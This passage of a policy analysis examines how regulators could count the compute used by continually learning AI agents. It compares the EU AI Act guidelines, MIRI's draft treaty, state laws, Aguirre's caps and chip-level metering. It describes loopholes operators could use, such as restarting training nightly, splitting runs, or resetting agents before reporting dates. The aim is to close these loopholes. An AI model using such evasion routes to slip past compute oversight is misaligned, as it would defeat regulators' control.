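A model in continuous training has no single moment of commitment, so one proposal would have the provider give notice when it adopts a training regime that it projects will pass the threshold within a defined period. The proposal does not specify how long that period should be.

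In the 100-day case, the provider must give notice at release if the period is six months, but not if it is 90 days. Ten days after release, the crossing falls within the 90-day period, but the provider makes no new commitment that day, so on a strict reading it never has to give notice. Repeating the projection every month would solve this, and it fits the Commission's instruction to monitor compute over the whole lifecycle.

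The Act itself sets no such period. A provider that knows on the day of release that its model will cross the threshold has two weeks to give notice, however far off the crossing is. A period is still useful for slow cases, because without one, a provider that counts only updates might have to give notice of an event 150 years away.

Projections are also less reliable for learning agents than for ordinary training, where the provider sets the size of the run in advance. An agent that learns from its jobs learns faster when it has more customers. If demand doubles, the 100 days become 50. Erben and colleagues want notifications to include the shortest and longest planned training times, and a provider could give a similar range for expected use.

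Their scheme also includes a second report when training is complete and a third when the model is final. An agent that never stops learning reaches neither stage, so a regulator would have to set dates for these reports. The Commission does something similar for models already over the threshold, whose providers must assess risks continuously and can add more thorough assessments at regular intervals and before important decisions. Saving a copy of the agent on each reporting date would give testers a fixed version to examine.

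Another provision in the guidelines could apply to learning agents. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. If the Commission agrees, the provider must notify the Commission again when the facts behind that decision change substantially. A few months of learning could be such a change, regardless of how much computation it used.

### A limit on each run of further training

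The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to prevent the development of superhuman AI until it is safe, has proposed a specific limit on further training after a model's original training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22. The treaty would also ban any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP.

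The post-training limit is mainly for models that already exist when the treaty takes effect. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and published the parameters of many of them. Governments can't take those models back, but Scher and colleagues think governments can stop people from making large modifications to them. The treaty therefore treats all further training of an existing model as post-training.

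The treaty's articles apply these limits to each run and do not add successive runs together. Article II defines a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters, and Article IV bans "any post-training run" above the limit. Article IV also lets anyone carry out runs below 10^22 FLOP without approval or oversight. Ruiloba Portilla, who wrote as a MIRI fellow, describes the limits as applying to each run. The drafters may have had a running total in mind, because the paper's summary of the agreement mentions restricting "total training FLOP".

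Suppose an agent uses slightly less than 10^22 FLOP a day on learning. If it never stops, its learning is plausibly a single process, which passes the limit on the eleventh day. If the operator restarts it every midnight, each day is a separate run that needs no approval. After a year the agent has used about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, some 36 times the limit.

The same applies to ordinary fine-tuning. Erben and colleagues estimate that one fine-tuning stage of Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The treaty would ban this stage if it counted as a single run, but the same work would need no approval if it were divided into 36 runs.

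An operator could do some of this on hardware that nobody monitors. The treaty requires monitoring only for clusters more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of these chips would need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24, which they consider long enough to make secret training impractical. But the post-training limit is 10^23 FLOP, which the same chips would reach in 73 days. In a year of week-long runs, the chips could perform about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, five times the limit, and no single run would need approval.

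Other parts of the treaty narrow this gap. Article VIII restricts research on training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds". This would cover someone who develops a way of dividing up training to stay under the limits, but it is harder to apply to an operator whose agents update every night for ordinary reasons. In monitored facilities, the treaty's technical body may also limit the speed of the connections between chips. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections than inference, so slow connections would let an agent work but make it hard to retrain a large model.

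The treaty also lets its technical body propose new definitions, and the body's head can change a threshold immediately for 30 days if waiting would be a security risk. Adding one sentence to the treaty would close the gap. It would apply the limit to all the post-training since the treaty took effect that led to a model's current version. California's law already counts a developer's later modifications together with the original training run. Counting only the updates that led to a particular version would leave out other people's separate modifications to the same public model.

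That sentence still wouldn't cover written memory. The treaty's definition of AI includes systems that "learn from experience and improve performance", but a training run requires a change in parameters, and the definition of frontier methods leaves out prompting. Scher and colleagues warn that innovations that make much better use of inference or fine-tuning would be a major risk to the agreement, and they would restrict research on better inference algorithms. The treaty could therefore stop researchers from inventing a better memory system, but its training limits wouldn't stop an operator from running an existing one and accumulating notes indefinitely.

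## Counting over the whole life of a model or agent

Under MIRI's draft treaty, an operator could stay below the limits for years by restarting an agent's training every midnight. A limit on lifetime computation would prevent this. It would cap the sum of the computation used in the agent's original training and everything the agent has computed since release, and a restart wouldn't reset that total.

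The argument for a lifetime total extends the one for training thresholds and has three premises. The first is that an agent's capabilities depend on all the computation that has gone into it, across all its sessions. The second is that old computation still matters, since otherwise there would be no reason to count it. The third is that a regulator can tell which agent is which over the years, since each total must be assigned to a particular agent.

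### What an agent keeps

The premise that absorbed computation determines ability rests on scaling laws for training, which don't cover the work an agent does afterwards. Much of that work has no lasting effect on the agent. Two hypothetical agents start from the same model and each use 10^23 FLOP in a year. One answers customers' questions and keeps nothing. The other solves engineering problems, trains on its best solutions and writes notes. Their lifetime totals are equal, but the first agent is no more capable than it was at the start. The premise therefore holds only for computation that lastingly changes the parameters or the memory.

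Even lasting changes to an agent add very little to a total that includes training. At the model size assumed earlier, OpenAI's agents used at least 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP on the Navier–Stokes problem. If one agent learned from all of that work, and its model took 10^26 FLOP to train, its lifetime total would rise by 0.026 per cent. The European Commission accepts a margin of error more than a thousand times larger. A regulator who wants to know how much an agent has learned from its work would have to ask for that figure separately.

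Old computation still matters in one respect, because parameters don't degrade over time. A model left unchanged for three years can do everything it could at release. But providers also remove abilities on purpose, and Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* that removing skills is much easier than adding them. If a provider uses 10^22 FLOP to remove a model's knowledge of how to grow dangerous viruses, the lifetime total rises as much as if the provider had used the same computation to add that knowledge. The European Commission's guidelines have this effect, because they count all parameter updates. Notes can also go out of date. Advice on a program's 2024 version may be wrong by 2026, but the computation that produced it still counts towards the total.

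### One model from pre-training onward

Paragraph 23 of the Commission's guidelines is the nearest thing in European law to a lifetime total. Providers develop models in repeated, interlinked steps, which makes it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. The Commission therefore reads "model" broadly and treats all the provider's work from the large pre-training run onward as one lifecycle. That run uses a large amount of data to build the model's general capabilities. Smaller experimental runs may come before it.

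The provider therefore keeps one set of technical documents and one compute total for the model, even if its January and June versions behave differently. The rule is practical because a large pre-training run is expensive and leaves records, and because the regulator doesn't have to judge how much the model has changed since.

It is less clear what happens when the provider starts a second large pre-training run. If the run starts from the old parameters, the result may be a new model, but the Commission still counts the old training compute toward it. Whether the model is new therefore affects the paperwork but not the total. If the run starts from random parameters, the old model's training is not counted in the total, even when the new model learns from the old one's outputs. The Commission lists distillation among the techniques that blur the boundary between models, but does not decide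 whether a distilled model continues the lifecycle of the model it learned from.

### When another company changes the model

The lifecycle rule covers only the provider and those who act for it. When another company modifies a model, the Commission treats that company as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

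The Commission chose a proportion because training a larger model on the same extra data takes more computation. With a fixed amount, companies could change small models far more than large ones before the rule applied. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have used a fixed amount. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it would have covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

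The Commission's test compares one modification with one original, and the guidelines contain no instruction for adding up a series of modifications. For example, a company could publish a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and five other companies could modify it in turn, using 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP each. No modification would exceed 28 per cent of the training compute behind the model it started from, so none of the five companies would become a provider under this test. But the final version would have taken a total of 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP to train, more than twice the threshold for systemic risk.

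The test is also lenient towards agents that learn on a customer's machines. When a customer modifies a model below the systemic-risk threshold, the Commission counts only the compute used for the updates. The agent in the 100-day example used 2.9 × 10^20 FLOP a day on updates, so it would take about 28 years to reach a third of its original training compute.

In the United States, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) also adds a developer's later modifications of a model to the original training run. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has nearly the same wording and the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The governor signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*.

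Both states therefore keep a running total of computation for a developer's model, and the count does not stop at the model's release. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that New York's original version also covered any model that a developer derived from a frontier model by distillation, which uses one model's outputs to train another. The amendment removed that provision, along with a requirement that the computation cost more than $100 million.

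The state wording also leaves a gap when two companies each do part of the training. Suppose one company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and another fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^25. The resulting model has used 1.1 × 10^26 operations in total, so it is a frontier model. But both states define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. Read literally, that describes neither company, so nobody has duties for the model.

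California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require a covered developer to publish a new transparency report before it deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. Neither law defines how much change is substantial, but both require large developers to explain in their own published safety frameworks how they decide.

### A new model when the behaviour changes

In a companion to the study by Erben and colleagues for the Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi and colleagues look for a test based on what the model does. They offer a way to measure how much a modified model has changed, but they find no objective point at which it becomes a new one and leave the choice of threshold to policymakers.

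They prefer to compare capability profiles, which give a model a score in each of four cognitive domains. A tester would measure the profile before and after the modification and add up the absolute differences. If a model's scores go from 4, 3, 3 and 2 to 4.5, 3, 3.5 and 2, the distance between the profiles is 1. The tester could instead use the largest single difference, here 0.5, but it wouldn't track the combined effect of successive changes as well.

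Two versions with the same profile can still answer individual questions differently. To detect this, Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a measure called Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement (CAPA). It compares the probabilities that the two versions assign to each option in multiple-choice questions, and corrects for the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would show:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

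If observed agreement is 0.8 and expected agreement is 0.6, CAPA is 0.5. Full agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Pacchiardi and colleagues think this measure suits general-purpose models less well because the result depends heavily on which questions the tester picks.

Testing every update takes effort, so they also consider substitutes for testing, such as the amount of computation or data used in the modification. They conclude that these substitutes need to be checked by experiment first, since some fine-tuning methods use far less computation than others. This is a weakness in the Commission's one-third test, which relies on computation alone.

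For an agent that keeps learning, the result also depends on the baseline. Suppose its profile moves by 0.1 a week, always in the same direction, and a distance of more than 1 makes a new model. The agent becomes a new model in the eleventh week if it is compared with the version at release, but never if it is compared with the previous week's version. The most sensible baseline is the last version examined, because the regulator needs to know whether that examination still applies.

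Under the AI Act, changes to a high-risk system that keeps learning after release don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the original assessment. This rule is hard to apply to agents. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, the intended purpose and risk class of general-purpose and agentic systems can be harder to identify. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider having providers calculate before release how far a given amount of fine-tuning could change a model's behaviour, but they know of no technique that can do this and doubt that one will appear soon.

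### Which agent is it?

These rules all track a model, but an agent may also have a memory, exist in many copies and use several models. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose identifiers for individual instances, comparable to the tail number of an aircraft. An instance is roughly one chat session, defined by a user and a context window (the text the model has in view). Asking for an answer to be regenerated creates a new instance. The identifier can link to information such as past incidents, external memory, the "ancestor" instances that created this one and the "descendant" instances it created.

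An instance is too small a unit for a lifetime count because an agent may work across thousands of sessions, and the basic definition of an instance leaves out memory. The links between instances are more useful because a regulator could use them to build a family tree showing which agents share a history. But in November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) concluded that it was too early to tell whether such schemes would be effective or practical at scale.

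In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) want the law to link each action to a responsible person and also to separate agents by their goals, because a penalty deters an agent only if it sets back the goals that agent pursues. Goals are the wrong criterion for a compute total, because two copies with opposite instructions have the same abilities and the same computation behind them.

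Their practical proposal, to create "A-corps", fits better. These would be registered companies that humans own and AI systems run, and each would hold money and computing resources in its own name. The company would persist while its agents changed, so a compute total could belong to it. But an owner could close one company and give its agents' memory to another, so the total would have to move with the memory.

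### Copies, forks and merged memories

In a hypothetical example, an agent has used 10^23 FLOP when its operator makes 100 copies and shuts down the original. Each copy then uses another 10^21 FLOP. The total is 2 × 10^23 FLOP, with 10^23 used before the copying and 10^23 after it.

| How the history counts | Each copy | Sum over the 100 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Each copy inherits all of it | 1.01 × 10^23 | 1.01 × 10^25 |
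| The copies share it equally | 2 × 10^21 | 2 × 10^23 |
| Each copy starts from zero | 10^21 | 10^23 |

If each copy inherits the original's full history, its own figure is right, since it can do whatever the original could. But adding the copies' figures together gives about 50 times the computation the chips did. Training thresholds already avoid this mistake. Every downloaded copy of Llama 3.1 405B has about 4 × 10^25 FLOP of training behind it, but nobody multiplies that by the number of downloads. Dividing the history equally among copies would let an operator lower each agent's figure by making more copies, and starting copies from zero would let an operator erase the history by making a single copy. A lifetime rule should therefore give each copy the full history, but count that shared history only once when adding copies together.

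Copies that go on to different work are forks, and each fork's total is the shared history plus its own work. Totals are harder to calculate when forks merge. If the operator pools the notes of all 100 copies in one memory, the merged agent's total is 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Adding the copies' totals would give 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP, because the shared history would count 100 times. Counting it only once requires a record of which agents were copied or merged from which.

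The same problem affects the Commission's rule for merged models, which counts the training behind all the parameters a developer combines. For example, a developer might make two variants of a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, use another 10^23 on each and average their parameters. The total is 8.2 × 10^24 if the shared training counts once and 1.62 × 10^25 if it counts twice, and only the larger figure exceeds the threshold. The guidelines don't address shared training, but counting it once is the better reading because the chips did it only once.

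A reset should lower the total, because an agent loses what it learned when its operator deletes its notes and restores its original parameters. But the operator could save a copy, reset the agent just before a reporting date and restore the copy afterwards. Each saved state should therefore have its own total, whatever the operator names it, and the operator should report the highest total among the states it still holds. An inspector would find it hard to check that the operator has kept no other copies.

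Operators can also replace an assistant's model and keep its memory. Suppose an assistant has spent two years at a company and built up notes that took 10^23 FLOP to produce. The operator then replaces its model, trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, with one trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Staff see the same assistant with the same memories, but the Commission treats the new model as a different model with its own lifecycle. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that remembered text only changes the input a model receives, although they accept that it may change the wider AI system.

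If we count compute for the agent, the total includes the new model's training and the work on the notes, or 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP. It could also include the training of the old model that wrote the notes, which would raise it to 1.41 × 10^25 FLOP, over the European threshold. The Commission's treatment of synthetic data supports the lower figure, since it leaves out the training of the model that wrote the data. In the lower figure, 99 per cent of the compute comes from training the new model, which the agent acquired that day.

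### Every long-lived agent crosses a fixed limit

Even with perfect records, crossing a fixed limit on lifetime computation may reflect an agent's age more than its ability, because an agent that keeps accumulating computation will eventually cross any such limit.

A regulator could discount old computation, for example by halving its weight every year. If an agent absorbs the same amount of computation each day, its discounted total then approaches a limit of about 1.44 years' worth (one year divided by the natural logarithm of 2). At 10^22 FLOP a day, the limit is 5.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so this work alone would never reach the European threshold of 10^25. But if the discount also applied to the original training, a model trained with 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP would drop below the threshold after about eight months without losing any ability. Discounting makes more sense for notes that go out of date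 than for parameters.

Raising the threshold does not change the total. The AI Act lets the Commission adjust its threshold as technology advances. California's Department of Technology must recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. New York's annual reports, which begin in 2028, will include any recommended changes to the law. If the European threshold doubled smoothly every year, it would be 1.2 × 10^25 on the day the agent in the 100-day example reached 10^25, and that agent would never reach the threshold if it kept learning at a constant rate.

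A rising threshold suits a law aimed at the most advanced models. The Commission expects the level of ability that counts as "high-impact" to change over time, and Erben and colleagues recommend compute thresholds for finding the leading models, not for tracking a specific level of ability. A rising threshold is poorly suited to fixed dangers, because an agent that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so after more capable agents exist.

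Reviewing a model when its total crosses the threshold is the better answer, because the total then doesn't have to measure ability accurately. The European procedure for contesting a classification already works roughly like this. The provider must show, with evidence such as benchmark results, that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones. Its duties continue while the Commission decides, and safeguards don't qualify it for an exemption. A provider whose agent crossed the threshold only because of its age would have a good case.

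One review isn't enough, because the total never falls back below the limit. A regulator could use the Commission's fraction and require another review each time the total has grown by a third. At 10^22 FLOP a day, an agent first reviewed at 10^25 FLOP would face its second review after 333 days, its third after another 444 and its fourth after another 593. The intervals lengthen because each day's computation is a smaller share of the growing total. An agent could still learn something dangerous with little computation between reviews, so testers would also need to compare its capability profile with the previous one at shorter, fixed intervals.

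## Counting over a period of time, and who could measure it

A regulator who counts over an agent's lifetime has to track copies, forks and merged memories for years. This isn't necessary when counting what a set of chips computes in a day, a month or a year, because the computation counts the same whichever agent is running. The total also resets at the end of each period, so an agent doesn't cross the limit just because it has been running for a long time.

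### Totals, speed and capacity

A rule of this type can limit the total computation in a period, in FLOP. It can instead limit speed, in FLOP/s, or installed capacity, which is the speed a set of chips would reach if all of them ran flat out. These quantities are related:

total in a period = average speed × length of the period ≤ installed capacity × length of the period

A limit on capacity therefore also limits speed and totals, while a limit on the total restricts only the average speed. For example, under a limit of 10^25 FLOP a year, a company could run about 320 Nvidia H100 chips nonstop all year, or use up the whole allowance in 28 hours with 100,000 of them.

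The revoked American order set its reporting level for clusters at 10^20 FLOP/s, which is about that larger size. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that the level applied only to clusters with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second. The table shows how quickly a cluster of this size computes, along with clusters of two smaller sizes from the proposals below.

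| H100 chips | Top speed | FLOP in a day | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s | 1.4 × 10^21 | 20 years |
| About 1,000 | 10^18 FLOP/s | 8.6 × 10^22 | 116 days |
| About 100,000 | 10^20 FLOP/s | 8.6 × 10^24 | 28 hours |

Real clusters are slower. If the largest one averaged 40 per cent of its top speed, it would need 69 hours.

A limit in FLOP/s also has to state the precision of the numbers used in the calculations. The speeds in the table are for 16-bit numbers, and an H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit ones. MIRI's draft treaty measures a cluster's capacity by multiplying its operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits, which gives the same result either way. But for a training run, it counts the total number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. A run that uses 8-bit numbers can therefore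 approach the treaty's limits twice as fast as the cluster's rated capacity suggests.

### A cap on speed

Aguirre (2023), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, called for hard national and international limits on computation to stop anyone from building AI that surpasses people in general. A later essay, *Keep the Future Human*, proposes in its chapter *How to not build AGI* (artificial general intelligence) capping the total computation behind any AI output at 10^27 FLOP and the speed at which an AI system computes at 10^20 FLOP/s.

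Aguirre wants to prevent a runaway development of superintelligence and thinks a prohibition needs limits that are as unambiguous as possible. Software crosses borders and costs almost nothing to copy, but advanced chips are scarce and expensive. Only a handful of companies design and make them, so governments could check compliance with those companies' help. The chips could report how much they had computed without revealing the data or the model. Aguirre calls total computation a very imperfect proxy for ability, but a measurable one.

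The essay's *Appendixes* define the total using a "compute causal graph". The graph contains every computation whose result could have changed the output, including the training of the model, the preparation of its data and any earlier AI outputs it used. It goes back to the last time a person significantly changed the input. This is an inherited count, but each computation appears in the graph only once, so the total doesn't double every day as it did for the agent that reread its notes. It also includes the training of a distilled model's teacher, which the European Commission leaves out. This count requires a complete record of which results went into which others, which many operators don't have.

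The appendixes define speed as the computation used for the next output, divided by the time since the last one. At the speed cap, a system takes 116 days to perform 10^27 FLOP. If an agent keeps reading its own earlier outputs, the computation used to produce them counts toward its total, so the cap on the total works like a lifetime limit. If its model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, the agent could run at the speed cap for 58 days before reaching the cap on the total.

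Aguirre takes the speed of a steadily running model to be roughly that of the whole cluster. That works if the cluster runs one system. But suppose a cluster computes at 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s and holds a million separate conversations. Counted as one system, it exceeds the cap, but each conversation counted separately uses 1.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s, less than 1/800,000 of the cap. A speed limit removes the need to define when a run ends, but someone still has to decide what belongs to the system.

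It is also doubtful that these particular limits would catch much. At the model size assumed earlier, OpenAI's agents averaged about 8 × 10^16 FLOP/s while producing the Navier–Stokes proof. That is less than a thousandth of the cap and only about a twelfth of 10^18 FLOP/s, the speed above which Aguirre would have companies report quarterly on their models. Aguirre concedes that a limit on computation is "a somewhat blunt tool" and is unlikely to prevent a dangerously powerful AGI unless the limit is quite low. Aguirre relies on legal liability and licensing for that, and uses the caps as a backstop against something more extreme.

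A speed limit also delays a computation without preventing it. The hypothetical search for a catalyst, which took 10^21 FLOP, would last 10 seconds at 10^20 FLOP/s and 17 minutes at 10^18 FLOP/s, and find the same catalyst either way. Limiting speed makes most sense where speed itself is the danger, for example if AI systems were improving their successors faster than people could check the results.

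### A cap on unmonitored chips

MIRI's treaty limits capacity by capping unmonitored clusters at 16 H100 chips, which reinforces its limits on training runs. Anything larger must be in a declared facility. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because very few individuals own that many chips. A lower number would also be harder to enforce. They expect governments to easily find data centres with 100,000 chips, and probably those with 10,000, but think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

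The cap restricts inference much less. Sixteen H100s running at top speed could have generated the tokens for the Navier–Stokes proof in 19 days, while OpenAI took 88 hours. Scher and colleagues know their framework is mainly about training. They write that if somebody had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe through inference, governments would have to control inference too, by more invasive means.

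A capacity rule still has to define a cluster, even though it doesn't have to define a run. The treaty counts chips together if they are in the same place, if the connections between separate machines exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if their owner has networked them to perform workloads together. The tests based on location and connection speed suit training, in which chips exchange enormous amounts of data. Agents that divide up a problem may exchange little more than text, so the shared workload test matters most for them. To apply it, an inspector has to know what the chips are working on, which again means deciding where a task begins and ends.

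A fixed capacity limit also becomes less effective if methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of given ability falls threefold each year. To keep the same control, the size limit for unmonitored clusters would have to fall just as fast, from 16 H100s to less than one H100 after three years. They give this as one reason for restricting research as well as chips.

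### What a period count avoids

A total for a period avoids most of the problems described in the earlier sections. In the two-day materials example, the weekly total is 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP whether the agents' work was one task or two. If a user's second question about a novel hits the cache, the total rises only by the small amount of computation the chips did, and if it misses, the total rises by the full amount. An operator gains nothing by restarting an agent's training at midnight, because the work before and after midnight counts toward the same monthly total.

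A meter on the chips of Osogami's self-improving agent adds up both inference and training, so no one needs to separate them. It records the work behind a stored result only once, when the chips do it, so twelve monthly totals add up to the year's actual computation. None of the inherited or amortised counts add up this way without extra records.

### What a monthly total hides

This simplicity also makes the figure hard to interpret, because the catalyst search adds as much to the month's total as a million ordinary answers of 10^15 FLOP each.

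Even a very large search would add little to a large provider's monthly total. The hypothetical provider that writes 100 million answers a day uses 6 × 10^23 FLOP a month. If it also ran something the size of the Navier–Stokes effort, its total would rise by about 4 per cent, less than an ordinary change in demand might add. A limit low enough to catch the search would already apply to the provider every month because of the answers it writes for customers, so the rule would in effect be based on the company's size.

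Results can also be used after the period in which they were computed. If the catalyst search finishes in December, the 1,000 tasks that use it in January add only 10^18 FLOP to January's total. A monthly total therefore works like the marginal count and has the same weakness. An operator can work on one problem for a year, stay under the limit every month, and finish with the results of twelve months of work.

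The most basic objection is that the total covers everything an operator runs, so it doesn't describe any single system. A company might run a thousand weak agents or one strong one on the same chips. If an agent works partly on its owner's machines and partly on rented ones, its computation is split between two totals, and the two operators might not know each other's totals.

A regulator can reduce these problems by totalling each customer account separately. A million people who each ask for a recipe then have a million small totals, while an account that runs a long search has a large one. But many accounts belong to companies that serve customers of their own, and their totals look the same as those from a long search. A high total is therefore a reason to ask what the computation was for, but isn't enough to show it.

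### Fixed and rolling windows

A fixed window follows the calendar. Suppose a rule allows 10^24 FLOP per calendar month, and an operator's cluster runs at 10^19 FLOP/s. The operator can use June's allowance in the last 28 hours of June and July's in the first 28 hours of July, performing 2 × 10^24 FLOP in less than two and a half days without exceeding the limit in either month.

A rolling window covers the most recent 30 days, so it would catch this burst on 1 July. It takes very little extra record-keeping, since the operator only has to store 30 daily totals. It is more awkward as a trigger for legal duties, because an operator close to the limit could go above and below it several times in a month. The rule would have to state how long a duty lasts once it begins.

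Neither type of window restricts steady use. An operator that performs 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP every day stays just under the monthly limit in both cases and reaches 1.2 × 10^25 in a year. A longer window would catch this, but it would also let an operator use a whole year's allowance in a few days. A regulator who worries about both could set both a short-term and a long-term limit. AI providers already do this to protect their capacity. Ansari reports that OpenAI limits customers' tokens both per minute and per day.

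Those commercial limits are high relative to the rules discussed here. Anthropic's Tier 4 allows up to 10 million input tokens a minute, compared with 30,000 in Tier 1. If a Tier 4 customer used the full allowance on a hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters, processing the input alone would take 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP a day and pass 10^22 in three and a half days.

### The comparison with banks

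Financial rules often count separate transactions together so that a customer can't avoid a report by splitting one large payment. A monthly total of computation for each account would work similarly.

Ansari's comparison with finance is about single transactions. It draws on the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering. Banks following these recommendations identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. Ansari infers that checking every transaction is feasible at scale if regulated companies stand between users and the system, as cloud providers do for AI. Financial regulators also adjust reporting thresholds over time, and Ansari thinks inference thresholds would need adjusting too. The financial system copes with evasion across borders only because governments spent thirty years building institutions to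 share information, and no equivalent institutions exist for inference.

A proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, which Ansari describes in the hardware paper, comes closer to adding transactions together. Cloud providers would keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours (one chip used for one hour) and set warnings at certain fractions of a legal threshold. On H100s, 10^25 FLOP takes at least 2.8 million chip-hours, so a provider might set a warning at half that, 1.4 million.

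Adding up amounts over time makes more sense for money or training than for inference. Ten payments of $1,000 move as much money as one of $10,000, and chip-hours spent on training one model all go into the same parameters. A million answers about recipes don't combine into anything, so a rule that treats them as one large quantity is based on a connection that doesn't exist. The financial approach therefore works for inference only as a way to find accounts that someone should review. As with a bank's report on a customer, flagging an account doesn't prove that anyone has done anything wrong.

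### What someone would have to record

Each unit of counting depends on different records, and the people who hold them differ too.

| Unit | What someone must record | Who is best placed to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Tokens read, written and cached, and the model's active parameters | The company that serves the model |
| Task | Which requests and agents served one goal | The operator of the agents |
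| Stored result | Its origin, the computation behind it and its later uses | The operator that produced it |
| Lifetime | All training, later learning, copies and mergers | The developer, and then every operator |
| Period | Chip-hours or FLOP for each account and day | The cloud provider or owner of the chips |
| Speed | FLOP/s over short intervals | The chip or the data centre |
| Capacity | The number and type of chips and how they connect | The owner, with an inspector to check |

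Compiling the records lower in the table takes less knowledge of what the computation was for. An inspector can count chips even when they are switched off, but only the people who set a task know everything that was part of it.

Cloud providers already collect most of the data needed to calculate a total over a period. According to Ansari, they record chip types, chip-hours, power draw and network traffic for billing and fraud detection. But each provider's records cover only its own machines, and nobody combines them across providers or with data on chips that companies own themselves.

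A regulator could compare the upper limit on computation given by chip-hours with the separate estimate given by tokens. Suppose the provider that uses 6 × 10^23 FLOP a month for its answers rents 1,000 H100s. At top speed, those chips could perform 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 30 days. Either they ran at 23 per cent of their top speed, or they also did something that the token count leaves out. The regulator couldn't tell which from the comparison, but would know how much computation the company has to account for.

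Electricity use is a cruder check. Data centres already meter their power, and large training runs draw a lot of it steadily. But weather models and molecular simulations can show the same pattern, and Ansari found no published study of how often a power-based method would mistake such work for AI training. Software that combines several signals does better. In one test it recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, though nobody had tried to evade detection. Even a perfect classifier would only separate training from other work, and enforcing a rule about inference requires examining that other work.

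### Counting inside the chip

A counter in the chip would not depend on any company's bookkeeping. H100s already have counters for FLOP, memory use and data traffic. Ansari considers them the cheapest starting point but the weakest against cheating, because they were designed for finding faults and ordinary system software can access them.

Researchers have proposed two sturdier designs. One would spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes, and when the allowance runs out, the chip stops unless it receives a new licence. Ten thousand such blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. The other design would put a separate processor in a sealed enclosure, where it could monitor everything that enters and leaves the AI chip and avoid counting the same work twice. Neither design has a working prototype. Ansari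 cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and another four years before enough of the world's chips would have the feature.

Aguirre thinks that software updates to existing chips could meet many of the scheme's early requirements, but that a lasting solution needs new hardware. At first, whoever holds the hardware would report its total computation to a national agency, and large clusters would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. Later, the chips would also report directly to an international agency.

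A chip can count operations, but it cannot record which customer's task they serve. On-chip counters would therefore make measurements of totals, speeds and capacity more reliable, but a count by task or by agent would still depend on software and the people who run it.

### How ready the tools are

Ansari lists twenty mechanisms for governing inference. Six monitor what a system does, seven verify the monitoring, and seven enforce limits. Ansari rates fifteen as currently deployable, two as near-term (two or three years away), two as needing research and development (five to ten years), and one as speculative.

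A measure is rated "currently deployable" here if at least one major provider already sells or uses the underlying technology. The rating doesn't mean the technology is good enough to enforce a law. Token meters, cache records, customer accounts and rate limits all have this rating. Using them together, a provider could now produce a daily or monthly total for each account.

Proving that the total is true is further off. One near-term mechanism would run the model in a protected area of the hardware that can certify which software it ran. Another would attach a mathematical proof to each output that a particular model produced it, but these proofs take far too much computation to be practical for the largest models. A third, speculative mechanism would record the energy each request uses, but no provider in the survey offers such a record. Until such tools exist, a regulator would mostly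 rely on what providers report. The hardware paper finds the same weakness in training rules, since the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check.

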